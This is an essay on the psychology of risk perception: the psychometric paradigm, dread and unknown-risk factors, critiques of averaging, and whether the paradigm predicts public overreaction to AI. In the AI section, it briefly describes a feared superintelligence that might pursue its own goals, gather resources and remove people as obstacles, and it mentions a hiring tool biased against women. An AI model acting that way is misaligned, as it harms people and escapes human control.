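# Dread, unfamiliarity and the perceived risk of AI

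## How psychologists came to measure perceived risk

Risk perception is a branch of psychology that studies how people judge danger and why their judgments often differ from accident statistics. In its standard method, the psychometric paradigm, researchers ask people to rate many hazards on many qualities, then look for the few dimensions that underlie the ratings. The first study, in 1978, covered the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Researchers have since applied the method to subjects including avian flu, genetically modified food and artificial intelligence.

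In this literature, a hazard is an activity, substance, technology or event that can cause harm, such as skiing, a pesticide, a reactor or a flood. Perceived risk is how risky people judge a hazard to be, as distinct from any measured or estimated rate of harm.

### The puzzle of nuclear power

In the 1970s motor vehicle accidents killed about 50,000 people a year in the United States. Nuclear power killed far fewer but frightened people more. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an opposition movement that had delayed the licensing and construction of American plants, and caused political turmoil in several European countries, even before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania.

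Fear of radiation is a poor explanation for people's dread of nuclear power. People did not dread diagnostic X-rays, which carry similar risks, and if anything underestimated their danger. Slovic and colleagues thought nuclear power's link with nuclear weapons might explain the difference.

Many lay estimates of the deaths from a nuclear disaster were far higher than the official one. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths. It put the odds against an accident of that size in the coming year, with 100 reactors running, at about 2,000,000 to 1. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), the same three psychologists calculated from people's answers how many deaths each respondent would expect if the next year were disastrous for nuclear power. The figure was more than 10,000 for almost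 40 per cent of respondents, and 100,000 or more for over a quarter.

Many technical experts concluded that the public was emotional and needed educating. They were accusing the public of what is now usually called overreaction, a response larger than the best available estimate of the harm justifies, while underreaction is a response smaller than that estimate justifies. Either accusation requires an estimate that deserves some trust. A committee that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study in 1978 was certain that the study understated its margins of error, but could not tell by how much.

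### Starr's revealed preferences

Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, made the best-known early attempt to work out how much risk a society will accept. In a 1969 article in *Science*, he proposed using the method of revealed preferences, which infers the answer from the risks people already tolerate and ignores what they say about risk. According to *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, Starr assumed that society had arrived by trial and error at an "essentially optimum" balance between the risks and benefits of any activity. If he was right, accident records and economic data already contain the trade-off that people find acceptable. That trade-off must also be stable over time to be useful for judging a new technology.

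Starr estimated the risk of death and the benefit per person for several common activities, and plotted one against the other. Activities that people choose, such as skiing, lay along one curve. Exposures that Starr counted as involuntary, such as electric power, lay along a second curve far below it. The gap between the curves gave the article its most famous result, that people accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as great as involuntary risks that bring the same benefit. Starr also suggested that acceptable risk grows with about the third power of benefit, so that an activity twice as beneficial may be eight times as dangerous before people object.

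Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, refitted Starr's curves to his own data by computer and got different numbers. For voluntary activities, the best fit was a power of 1.8. The involuntary curve rested on four points (motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards), and Starr had placed natural hazards at an arbitrary position because they had no benefit to plot. With that point removed, the other three gave roughly a sixth power. The two refitted lines also cross, so the ratio between them is not a constant 1,000. Drivers might also dispute the classification of motor vehicles as an involuntary risk.

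The results depended heavily on how the analyst priced a benefit. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per American per year by estimating how much national output would be lost without it. Otway and Cohen used the economic product of the utilities and got about $100 at most. Part of the evidence for the cubic law came from miners, whose accident rates rose steeply with their wages. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour as ordinary pay for ordinary work, the curve became close to a straight line. They still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid exposure matter to people, but they rejected the precise multiple of 1,000, which is best read as a rough sign of direction.

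The method itself is also open to objection, because people decide based on the risks they believe they are running, and accident records show only the risks they actually ran. A table of past deaths can't show what drivers or miners thought their chances were.

### Asking people directly

Doubts about Starr's assumptions led Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and their colleagues Read and Combs to take the opposite approach. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), they collected expressed preferences by asking people for their views. Their 76 participants were members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, and members' husbands, all in Oregon. The researchers described the group as liberal and environmentally minded, so it was not representative of the country. The details of the procedure below come from *What makes risk acceptable* by Fox-Glassman and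 Weber (2016), who reran the study online in 2013 with 75 usable participants and kept as close to the original wording as they could.

Each participant worked through the same list of 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, alcohol, handguns, food colouring, police work, surgery, vaccinations, motor vehicles and nuclear power. Participants read in the instructions that the task was "difficult, if not impossible", but that it was like voting on laws about handguns or highway safety, where nobody has all the facts either.

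Some participants rated risk first. They were to consider the risk of dying as a consequence of each item, including less direct dangers. Electricity, for example, can electrocute a householder, but it also endangers the miners who dig the coal used to generate it. Participants sorted index cards from least to most risky, gave the least risky item a 10, and scored the rest in proportion. A score of 12 meant that an item was 20 per cent riskier than the least risky one, and 200 meant that it was twenty times as risky. There was no upper limit, and the highest average score was 250.

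Other participants judged benefit in the same way, counting jobs, money, enjoyment and contributions to health. For swimming, they were to include the manufacture and sale of swimsuits but leave out drownings. Each group made only one of the two judgments, so nobody could adjust a risk score to match a benefit score.

All participants then judged whether the present risk of each item was acceptable. The instructions defined an acceptable level as "good enough", meaning that more safety would not be worth what it would take to achieve. Participants could answer that an item was acceptable now, that it was too risky and had to be a given number of times safer, or that it could be a given number of times riskier. The researchers divided perceived risk by this factor to get an acceptable level. For example, if people rate a hazard at 50 and want it five times safer, its acceptable risk is 10.

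About half of the 1978 judgments were that an item should be safer, 40 per cent that its risk was about right, and 10 per cent that it could be riskier. That sits badly with Starr's premise. People who lived with society's supposedly optimum balance thought that much of it was wrong. Nor did perceived risk have much to do with perceived benefit across the 30 items. Starr did get some support from the adjusted figures, since people would tolerate more risk from things they saw as more beneficial. The correlation was modest: 0.42 among those who had first rated risk and 0.31 among those who had first rated benefit. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that two sets of numbers have no straight-line relation.)

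The last task has influenced later research the most. Participants rated all 30 items on nine seven-point scales. Each scale covered one risk characteristic, a quality of a hazard that might make it seem more or less risky. Participants rated the whole list on one scale before starting the next. The two right-hand columns give the average ratings of motor vehicles and nuclear power that Fox-Glassman and Weber collected in 2013.

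| Risk characteristic | 1 means | 7 means | Motor vehicles | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | voluntary | involuntary | 3.04 | 5.08 |
| Immediacy of death or injury | immediate | delayed | 2.23 | 4.39 |
| Knowledge among those exposed | known precisely | not known | 2.14 | 3.59 |
| Knowledge in science | known precisely | not known | 2.15 | 2.47 |
| Control through skill or diligence | uncontrollable | controllable | 4.41 | 2.19 |
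| Newness | new | old | 5.70 | 3.73 |
| Deaths one at a time or many at once | chronic | catastrophic | 4.10 | 5.97 |
| Calm acceptance or gut-level dread | common | dread | 2.56 | 5.28 |
| Severity when something goes wrong | certain not to be fatal | certain to be fatal | 4.68 | 5.71 |

Participants in 2013 rated cars and nuclear reactors furthest apart on dread, by 2.7 points, and closest on how well science understands the danger, by 0.3. They saw nuclear power as a hazard that people dread, do not choose and cannot avoid by being careful, but not as one that scientists understand especially poorly. The contrast was even starker in the 1970s. *Rating the Risks* reports that nuclear power scored at or near the undesirable extreme on all the characteristics, while X-rays and ordinary electric power did not.

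The psychologists could find technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 items, and they compared these with ratings of risk. A group of experts gave ratings so close to the estimates that they seemed to treat "risk" and "annual deaths" as the same thing. Lay people's ratings followed the estimates only moderately, which was a good reason to look beyond death counts.

Ignorance is only part of the explanation. In a separate experiment, students and League members were told the annual death toll from car accidents and then estimated the tolls from 40 other causes. They made some large errors, such as ranking homicide above diabetes, and they tended to overestimate deaths from rare causes and underestimate deaths from common ones. Still, they usually knew which causes killed the most people and which killed the fewest. When they were asked about risk instead of deaths, their answers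 also reflected other factors, such as the potential for catastrophe.

### What factor analysis does

Rating 30 hazards on nine scales produces 270 averages, which are too many to take in, and many of them are redundant. People who see a risk as voluntary typically also see it as controllable and well understood. In the 2013 data, the correlation between the voluntariness and control scales was −0.80. It is negative only because a 7 means "involuntary" on one scale and "controllable" on the other. Factor analysis is a statistical method that replaces many correlated ratings like these with a few underlying dimensions, called factors.

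A small example shows the idea. The ratings below are invented, and a high number on every scale means more of the quality named.

| Hazard | Dread | Kills many at once | New | Unknown to science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Large dam | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| New food additive | 2 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| New type of reactor | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

The first two columns rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.92, and so do the last two. The two pairs are almost unrelated, so knowing that people dread the dam barely helps predict whether they think it is new. Averaging each pair gives every hazard two scores: 1.5 and 1.5 for stairs, 6.5 and 1.5 for the dam, 1.5 and 6.5 for the additive, and 6.5 and 6.5 for the reactor. These eight numbers keep about 96 per cent of the variation in the original sixteen and can be plotted on a graph with one factor on each axis.

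Real ratings are messier, so a computer has to find the groupings. The Oregon researchers used a version called principal components analysis, which starts from the correlations between every pair of scales (36 pairs for nine scales). It finds the weighted sum of scales that captures the most variation among the hazards. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains, and so on until further sums add little. A final step, called rotation, turns the axes of the map so that each scale lines up as closely as possible with a single factor.

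The computer calculates the weights, but researchers name each factor for what its most heavily weighted scales seem to share. The analysis cannot reveal a quality that nobody asked about. It also uses group averages, so it shows how hazards differ but can hide disagreement between people. Two factors were enough for the nine scales of 1978, and the researchers came to call them dread risk and unknown risk.

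## Dread risk and unknown risk, and how well the two factors hold up

Thirty hazards and nine scales gave a map with little detail, so Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein repeated the Oregon study with longer lists of hazards and twice as many scales. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), an article in *Science*, presented the best-known result, a map of 81 hazards that people had rated on 18 risk characteristics. The added scales covered such things as whether the harm is distributed fairly and whether it affects future generations.

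### The map of 81 hazards

The horizontal axis of the map is dread risk. Hazards score high on it when people dread them, feel unable to control them, expect the harm to be fatal and think it could kill many people at once. They also score high when the danger and the benefits go to different people. The vertical axis is unknown risk. A hazard scores high on it when its harm is new, delayed and hard to observe, and when neither scientists nor the people exposed know much about it.

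| Hazard | Dread risk | Unknown risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | extremely high | near the middle |
| DNA technology | somewhat above the middle | very high |
| Handguns | somewhat above the middle | very low |
| Bicycles | low | low |

People know how a handgun kills, and it kills immediately. DNA technology, then in its early years, was nearly the opposite, because nobody could point to its victims or say when any would appear. People find nuclear weapons terrifying but don't find them mysterious.

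Each position is relative to the rest of the list. If researchers added fifty kinds of bomb, handguns would drift towards the calm end of the map without anybody changing their mind about handguns. The map also leaves out a third factor, the number of people exposed, which researchers have found repeatedly, according to a review of theories of risk regulation by Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues (2018), *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*

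Dread risk predicted lay people's views much better than unknown risk did. The higher a hazard scored on dread risk, the riskier they judged it and the more they wanted strict government regulation to reduce the danger. Slovic also used the map to discuss signal potential, which is how much people see an accident as a warning of worse to come.

The Oregon data had already pointed towards dread. Fox-Glassman and Weber list the original correlations with perceived risk: 0.64 for dread, but only 0.08 for voluntariness, 0.05 for newness and −0.04 for control. The low figure for voluntariness is surprising, because Starr had claimed that people accept voluntary risks a thousand times as great as involuntary ones. The two findings are compatible, since Starr was writing about the risk people accept in return for a benefit, not how risky they think something is. But if voluntariness matters so much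 for acceptance, we might expect it to have some effect on perceived risk too.

Neither factor was closely related to the ratings of the experts, who treated risk as roughly equivalent to annual deaths. The League members and their husbands ranked nuclear power first for risk among the 30 activities and technologies, while the experts ranked it 20th. The League group ranked X-rays 22nd, and the experts ranked them seventh.

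Later writers have relied heavily on this comparison, but it can't support strong conclusions. Lennart Sjöberg, a risk researcher at the Stockholm School of Economics and one of the paradigm's sharpest critics, objected in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (2002) that the experts were a very small group of professional risk assessors who gave opinions on a huge range of hazards. Few people can be experts on pesticides, mountain climbing and surgery. According to Sjöberg, specialists judging their own subject behave differently. Their judgments have much the same structure as the public's, but they see less danger in the things they are responsible for. Swedish nuclear specialists rated nuclear power as far less risky than the public did, but rated radon, a natural radioactive gas, about the same. Food specialists showed a similar pattern.

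Rowe and Wright, in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with the public. They found little evidence that experts judge risk differently or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and in the later ones the experts also differed from the public in social and demographic traits associated with higher or lower ratings of risk.

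Experts and the public do seem to judge radiation risks differently. Slovic (2012), in *The perception gap*, reports that most radiation experts see less risk than the public in nuclear power and nuclear waste, and more in X-rays and radon. This agrees with Sjöberg's Swedish result for nuclear power but conflicts with it for radon. A gap on one subject does not establish a general rule that experts count deaths and everyone else responds to dread.

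### The same questions in 2013

Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited their participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them $3 for a task that took about 90 minutes. The sample was more varied than the Oregon one, though it also leaned left. The averages for perceived risk come from only 33 of the 75 participants, because the other 42 rated benefit instead.

Even so, the order of the 30 items had changed little in 35 years. The 1978 and 2013 rankings correlated at 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit. Handguns, nuclear power and smoking were still near the top for risk, and food colouring and home appliances were still near the bottom.

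Two factors again summed up the nine scales. Together they accounted for 84 per cent of the variation among hazards in 2013, compared with 80 per cent in 1978. The share of the factor later called unknown risk fell from 59 to 47 per cent, while that of the factor later called dread risk rose from 21 to 37 per cent.

The characteristics that made up each factor had also shifted. In the 1978 analysis, lack of control and involuntary exposure were grouped with newness and lack of knowledge. In 2013, control was grouped mainly with dread, and voluntariness was split almost evenly between the two factors. This is closer to the 1987 map, where both characteristics are part of dread risk. So "dread risk" refers to a broadly similar cluster of characteristics from study to study, but exactly which ones it includes depends on the hazards, the scales and the people.

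Some hazards' ratings had changed a lot since 1978. Nuclear power, then an outlier on both factors, had dropped to tenth of the 30 items on unknown risk but was still highly dreaded. Commercial aviation had become less dreaded, though it still ranked second on that factor. Vaccinations had risen on both factors, as had school and college football. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest reasons, such as publicity about concussion in football, but they treat the changes as approximate because both samples were small.

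People had also become more satisfied with current levels of risk. They judged that 26 per cent of risks should be lower, down from 50 per cent, and that 66 per cent were about right, up from 40 per cent. A bigger problem for the paradigm is that the link between perceiving a risk and wanting less of it had nearly disappeared. In 1978 the correlation between an item's perceived risk and how much safer people wanted it to be was 0.75 in one group and 0.66 in the other. In 2013 the correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, neither significantly different from zero. People rated handguns the riskiest item, but on average they wanted almost no change in how safe handguns were.

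Some of the figures behind this result are hard to believe. The participants who had rated risk wanted skiing to be 12 times safer but were content with smoking as it was. Those who had rated benefit answered similarly, so one eccentric respondent can't be the cause. Someone should repeat this part of the study before anybody concludes that perceived risk no longer correlates with a desire for more safety.

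Together, the two factors explained about 60 per cent of the variance in perceived risk, measured as each hazard's average risk rating. A one-unit rise in dread risk went with a 4.4-point rise in perceived risk, but a one-unit rise in unknown risk went with a 4.5-point fall. This fall was also a surprise: people rated the hazards they understood better as more dangerous.

The list of hazards partly explains this. The items with high perceived risk included handguns, smoking, firefighting, police work and motor vehicles, all of them deadly and familiar. Almost nothing on the list was still new by 2013. Participants rated nuclear power as the newest item, but still placed it near the middle of the scale from new to old. A list like this can show that familiarity doesn't make guns seem safe, but it is a poor test of how people respond to a new technology.

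Fox-Glassman and Weber also predicted perceived risk from all nine scales at once, and the association with newness reversed. With the other eight scales held constant, a hazard that was one point newer was rated 14 points riskier. Dread and severity, the two strongest predictors in 1978, no longer made a significant separate contribution. Each of these weights is weak evidence by itself, because the scales overlap heavily (newness and knowledge among those exposed had a correlation of −0.86) and 30 hazards provide little data for separating their contributions.

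### A thousand risks

A bigger list helps with that problem. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, built the Basel Risk Norms, a data set of 1,004 risks. They started with 10,351 nouns and verbs, used human votes and a computer measure of similarity to find those that could count as risks, and removed rare words and near-duplicates. The final list includes vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence.

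In one online sample, 1,506 people each rated how risky or safe 100 items were, on a scale from −100 to 100. In a separate online sample, 2,360 people each rated 20 items on the same nine characteristics as in 1978. If the same people had rated both dread and risk, a habit of giving high scores to everything would have made the two look related. Using separate samples prevents this.

The nine characteristics explained 81.8 per cent of the variance in average risk ratings. Hussain and colleagues got this figure by fitting a formula to nine-tenths of the risks, using it to predict the ratings of the remaining tenth, and repeating the process with different divisions of the list. Because they tested the formula on risks they hadn't used to fit it, this is the best evidence that researchers can use the ratings to learn about perceived risk in general, and not just about the particular 30 items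 chosen in Oregon.

That success, however, comes from using all nine scales together, not from the two-factor map. In Hussain and colleagues' principal components analysis, the first two components captured almost 80 per cent of the variation in the nine scales. (This figure measures how well two numbers can stand in for nine and, unlike the 81.8 per cent, doesn't involve risk ratings.) The total resembles the familiar result, but nearly all of it came from the first component. The second captured only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth.

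The first component looked like dread risk, with strong contributions from dread and fatal consequences. Its correlation with perceived risk was 0.82, so it alone could account for about two-thirds of the variance. The second component did not reproduce unknown risk. Some qualities that should have defined it, including newness and whether people know the risk, were at least as closely tied to the first component. Several of the smaller components were also somewhat related to perceived risk. Hussain and colleagues concluded that dividing risk perception into dread and unknown risk may be too simple when the list of risks is long.

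An older British survey offers one explanation for the trouble with unknown risk. In Norfolk, Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1996), in *Integrating sociological and psychological approaches to public perceptions of environmental risks*, interviewed people about 13 hazards, including nuclear power, sunbathing, genetic engineering and war, and also ran focus groups. Like Fox-Glassman and Weber, they found that people gave *lower* risk ratings on average to hazards that those exposed knew little about. Talking to the participants showed why a single scale for knowledge might give erratic results. People understood "lack of knowledge among those exposed" in at least three ways:

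- Some of the time it meant that ignorance is bliss, and you can't worry about what you have never heard of.
- It could also mean a loss of choice, because people who don't know about a danger can't avoid it.
- It could mean that governments and companies were hiding what they knew.

Only the first of these makes a hazard less worrying. All three came up in every focus group, and the same people seemed to hold them at once. An average of such answers depends on which meaning each hazard brings to mind, which might be concealment for a chemical in food or bliss for a household gadget.

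### Comparing hazards and comparing people

Nearly all the correlations above compare hazards, using ratings averaged over people. They show that the hazards people dread more on average are also the ones they think riskier on average. It doesn't follow that a person who dreads nuclear power more than her neighbour will also think it riskier than he does.

Suppose four people rate three hazards for dread and risk from 1 to 7. The numbers below are invented. Each cell gives the dread rating first, then the risk rating.

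| | Bicycles | Pesticides | Reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |
| Bob | 1, 3 | 3, 5 | 5, 7 |
| Cath | 3, 1 | 5, 3 | 7, 5 |
| Dan | 3, 3 | 5, 5 | 7, 7 |
| Average | 2, 2 | 4, 4 | 6, 6 |

In the bottom row, average dread and average perceived risk are both 2, 4 and 6 for the three hazards. The correlation across hazards is therefore 1, meaning that a hazard's average dread exactly predicts its average perceived risk.

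In the column for reactors, Ann and Bob both give dread a 5, but Ann rates the risk at 5 and Bob rates it at 7. Cath and Dan both give dread a 7, and they also rate the risk at 5 and 7. Knowing how much a person dreads reactors therefore doesn't help in guessing how risky that person thinks they are. The correlation across people is 0 for reactors, bicycles and pesticides.

Both results are correct. All four people agree that reactors are worse than pesticides and pesticides are worse than bicycles, and the averages reflect that agreement. Each person also has habits in using the scales, and these habits are unrelated to one another. Averaging removes them, but when we compare people on a single hazard, they are the only differences we see.

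Pooling all twelve pairs of ratings without averaging gives a correlation of 0.73. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so dread explains 100 per cent of the variance in the averages, 53 per cent in the pooled ratings, and none among people judging the same hazard.

Sjöberg's main criticism of the paradigm is that it explains so much of the variance in perceived risk only because it uses average ratings. The original researchers claimed to explain 60 per cent or more. With individual ratings, Sjöberg puts the figure at about 20 per cent, both in the 2002 paper and in *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000). Treating a pattern among averages as a pattern among individuals is what statisticians call the ecological fallacy.

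Marris and colleagues analysed 131 people's answers about 13 hazards in two ways, by averaging the answers for each hazard and by comparing individuals. In the averages, the correlation between delayed effects and riskiness was 0.74. Among individuals rating sunbathing, it was 0.30. That drop was typical, but some relationships disappeared for most or all of the hazards. Average ratings of unfairness and unacceptability had a correlation of 0.78, but among individuals the two judgments went together for only four of the 13 hazards. The averages also showed a strong link between how much people thought those exposed knew about a hazard and how many injuries they expected. Among individuals, this link was absent for all 13.

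Dread did much better. For most of the hazards, people who felt more dread also tended to see more risk, however the interviewers defined risk. The same was true of people who saw more harm to future generations. Marris and colleagues found that all nine characteristics together explained between 14 and 50 per cent of the variance in perceived risk among people for every hazard except war, for which they explained less. They also describe a German survey of 408 people by Schütz and colleagues, in which the range was 21 to 57 per cent. Sjöberg's 20 per cent is therefore towards the low end of what others have found, but it is a much better estimate for individuals than 60 or 80 per cent.

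Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007) defend the paradigm in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*. They accept that averaging inflates the relationships, but point out that most researchers who stopped averaging also switched from comparing hazards to comparing people. The fall in explanatory power could have come from either change. In the invented example, giving up averages lowers the figure from 100 to 53 per cent, and switching to comparing people lowers it to zero. A follow-up, *Participant-focused analysis* (2008), reports that the usual kinds of factor explain individual judgments better than critics had supposed. However, its two factors for telling people apart were catastrophic potential and social and personal exposure, rather than the original dread risk and unknown risk.

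The objection applies when the paradigm is used to draw conclusions about individuals. The averages can be used to explain why a country argues about reactors and not about bicycles, because that question is about hazards. They can't show which citizens will be frightened of reactors, or whether making one person dread them less would change that person's view of the risk. A survey of a single technology can compare only people, so its correlations are likely to be smaller than the famous ones based on averages, even if the paradigm is sound. The Basel data can't show whether the paradigm holds for individuals, because no participant rated both risk and its characteristics.

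### What the scales leave out

Researchers chose the scales, so they could have left out qualities that matter to people. Hussain and colleagues estimated the effect of any omissions using word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a word. Risk researchers did not choose the qualities these numbers represent. Some of the embeddings came from enormous collections of text, and another came from a project in which over 90,000 people responded to cue words with whatever came to mind.

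Hussain and colleagues found that the nine scales predicted perceived risk better than any single embedding, including those built from hundreds of billions of words of text, which suggests that the psychologists of the 1970s chose the scales well. The scales explained 81.8 per cent of the variance, and the best embedding, built from people's associations, explained 74.9 per cent. Adding that embedding to the scales raised the total to 91.0 per cent. Part of what the scales had missed was emotional tone, and part was how common or familiar the word is.

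Sjöberg proposes tampering with nature as a missing factor, meaning the sense that a technology interferes with natural processes that people ought to leave alone. Adding such a factor, which Sjöberg also calls unnatural risk, improved the predictions considerably, and in some data sets it replaced dread as a predictor. Somebody might object to gene technology on these grounds, for example, without expecting many deaths. The objection is partly moral. Sjöberg's *Risk Perception* (1998), a review of work on nuclear waste, argues that attitudes and moral values matter a great deal and that perceived risk depends less on dispassionate thinking than psychologists had assumed.

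Trust was missing from the early scales as well. Marris and colleagues consider this a serious gap, because they think trust, blame and accountability are closely connected to the hazards that score high on both factors. Slovic later took up the subject, and *The perception gap* lists trust among the things that decide whether people accept a risk. Researchers disagree about how much trust helps to explain perceived risk. According to Sjöberg, most studies find that it explains only about 10 per cent of the variance. One study found a much stronger relationship, but Sjöberg thinks this was because it measured trust and risk with similar-looking attitude questions. After voters in two small Swedish communities rejected further feasibility studies for a nuclear waste store, some residents who were interviewed did not distrust the industry or the authorities but still did not want to host the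 waste. Sjöberg suspected that they doubted science itself, and later found that the belief that science doesn't have all the answers mattered more than distrust of experts or organisations.

None of the rivals has clearly done better. Cultural theory, which traces people's fears to their views about how society should work, explained at most 14 per cent of the variance in the Norfolk survey, and Sjöberg puts the usual figure at 5 to 10 per cent. Sjöberg's own model uses a person's attitude to the technology, their general sensitivity to risk and their specific fear of the hazard, and explains 30 to 40 per cent or more. That is an improvement on 20 per cent, but fearing a hazard is so close to judging it risky that we would expect one to predict the other.

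Sjöberg points out that dread has the same weakness. People could easily dread a hazard because they already think it is dangerous, though psychologists usually write as if dread makes them see it as risky. A correlation at either level can't separate these possibilities. It is therefore safer to treat high dread as a sign that people will see a hazard as risky than as the explanation.

The word "risk" is also ambiguous. Marris and colleagues had people rate each of 13 hazards for riskiness in general and then for deaths, injuries, environmental harm and unacceptability. Using average ratings for each hazard, riskiness correlated at 0.69 with unacceptability and 0.63 with environmental harm, but only 0.33 with deaths. Nuclear power, genetic engineering and ozone depletion all scored high for riskiness, although respondents did not think they killed or injured many people. Part of the gap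 between perceived risk and the death toll may therefore arise because respondents reasonably consider more than deaths when they rate risk.

Risk ratings also depend on whose risk is being rated. Sjöberg reports that people rate most dangers as greater for others than for themselves. The gap is widest for dangers they feel they can control, so it is large for smoking and small for nuclear power. When a questionnaire doesn't specify whose risk it means, people seem to rate the risk to others. But for technological and environmental hazards, over which they feel little control, their demands for government action are more closely related to the risk they see to themselves. A survey that asks only how risky a technology is may therefore measure the judgment that matters less for policy.

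## Why the paradigm is taken to predict overreaction to AI

The psychometric paradigm describes which hazards people find risky. It makes no claim about how worried they ought to be, so anyone who concludes from it that the public will overreact to AI has to add something. The full argument has four steps:

1. AI has the qualities of a dreaded, unknown hazard.
2. People see such hazards as very risky and want strict controls on them.
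3. Accidents with such hazards have high signal potential, so even a small one alarms people as a warning of worse to come.
4. The public response is then larger than the likely harm justifies.

The legal scholar Sunstein and the economist Zeckhauser (2010) give a general version of the argument in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*. They argue that when people judge risks emotionally, they neglect how likely a disaster is and exaggerate the benefits of guarding against it, which leads to "harmful overreactions to risks" in private life and in politics.

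### Three things called AI

The word "AI" covers a chatbot that drafts emails, a program that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, and a possible future system more capable than people at almost everything. These have little in common as hazards. The table gives a rough profile of each, based on how such systems work rather than on survey ratings.

| Risk characteristic | Chatbot | Automated decision about a person | System more capable than people |
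|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | mostly chosen | imposed | imposed on almost everyone |
| Control | users can check or ignore an answer | little, unless the person can appeal | possibly none |
| Catastrophic potential | low in ordinary use | low, with harm to one person at a time | extreme |
| Fairness | users get much of the benefit and much of the risk | the organisation benefits and the person bears the errors | a few companies decide and everyone is exposed |
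| Newness | new, but quickly becoming familiar | fairly new | as new as a hazard can be |
| Observability | many errors are easy to see | the result is visible, the reasons often are not | no safety record to observe |

People mostly choose to use chatbots and can stop whenever they like, which should keep fear down. According to Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a list of influences on fear that Slovic reviewed, people are much more afraid of a risk imposed on them than of the same risk when they choose it. A driver who is making a call herself may still be alarmed to see someone on the phone in the next car. Fear of chatbots should rise if an employer insists that staff use them, or if one person's use harms others.

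Applicants don't choose to have a decision automated, may not know that a program was involved, and see only the result. Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024), in *Are the robots taking over?*, mention a hiring tool at Amazon, since retired, that was biased against women. A woman it turned down could not have seen that bias in her own rejection. But such decisions affect one person at a time, as Hilliard and colleagues note of credit scoring, and are seldom fatal, so they have the involuntary and unfair qualities of dread risk but not the deadly and catastrophic ones.

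The overreaction argument fits only the system more capable than people well, often called a superintelligence. An essay in the Winter 2025 issue of the British magazine New Humanist explains the two ideas behind the fear of it. Its goals might differ from ours, and whatever its goals were, it might gather resources and remove obstacles, including people. Lack of control is one quality among many for a pesticide or a dam, but losing control of a superintelligence would be the accident itself. The danger would also extend to people not yet born. But the benefits might be enormous and widely shared. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told the magazine that every path to a really great future for humanity must eventually go through superintelligence.

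Someone who tells a pollster that AI is risky might mean any of the three, or something else. According to Hilliard and colleagues, some people don't distinguish AI from robots. Uses of AI also differ, so Dong, Conway and colleagues asked 10,000 people in 20 countries about six separate occupations, including doctor, judge and care worker.

Hilliard and colleagues suggest that people most fear general-purpose systems, because nobody can say quite what these are for or who would be to blame if they went wrong. They think people are happier about AI with a definite job, such as helping doctors, but admit that few researchers have studied this. Their suggestion agrees with the table, where the hazard with the vaguest purpose also has the most frightening profile.

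The table has no row for dread because analysts have to ask people whether they dread a system, whereas they can work out from its design whether exposure to it is voluntary. A superintelligence could have every quality in the right-hand column without people dreading it, if they think of it as fiction.

### From dread to demands for control

Dread predicts perceived risk far better than unfamiliarity does. Voluntariness and control account for much of the contrast between a chatbot and an automated decision, but in the original Oregon data they hardly predicted perceived risk at all. People would therefore have to dread AI for the paradigm to predict overreaction; it is not enough that AI is new and that nobody asked for it.

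Unfamiliarity may still add to perceived risk. Nieman Reports cites a poll from 2000, when mad cow disease had just turned up in a handful of German cows. In the poll, 85 per cent of people in Germany thought the disease was a serious threat to public health, compared with only 40 per cent in Britain, where it had killed more than 100 people. Nieman Reports attributes the difference to the British having lived with the disease for 14 years. But the disease was also a big news story in Germany at the time, and one poll in two countries can't show whether unfamiliarity or news coverage made the difference.

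If familiarity calms people, fear of AI should fade as more of them use it. Hilliard and colleagues report that regular users of generative AI are almost twice as likely as non-users to be optimistic about it. They attribute this to familiarity, but it could equally be that optimists are quicker to try it.

People are also less afraid of hazards that they think bring benefits, and the benefits of AI are easier to notice than those of nuclear power. A reactor supplies the same electricity as a coal plant, whereas a chatbot gives its user something useful within seconds. The essay in New Humanist argues similarly that it is hard to rally people against a superintelligent machine that might cure a relative's cancer.

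The evidence that perceived risk leads to demands for control is weaker. The link was strong in the 1978 Oregon study but had almost vanished in the 2013 rerun, so it is a shaky basis for predicting that a frightened public will insist on strict rules for AI.

### Accidents as warnings

During the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, reports circulated that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor could explode within two days, blow the head off the reactor and release radioactive material. The bubble did not explode, and Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, thought it unlikely that anyone would die from the radiation that did escape. Yet few accidents in American history had done society so much damage. It devastated the company that ran the plant, led to stricter regulation, reduced the operation of reactors worldwide and increased opposition to nuclear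 power. It may even have made people more worried about chemical plants and genetic engineering.

Kasperson and colleagues, who included Slovic, explain the disturbance an accident causes by its signal potential, or signal value, which is what people think it implies about future accidents. A train crash that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because people understand trains. A small accident in a reactor or a DNA laboratory can cause far more if people conclude that nobody understands the technology or has it under control.

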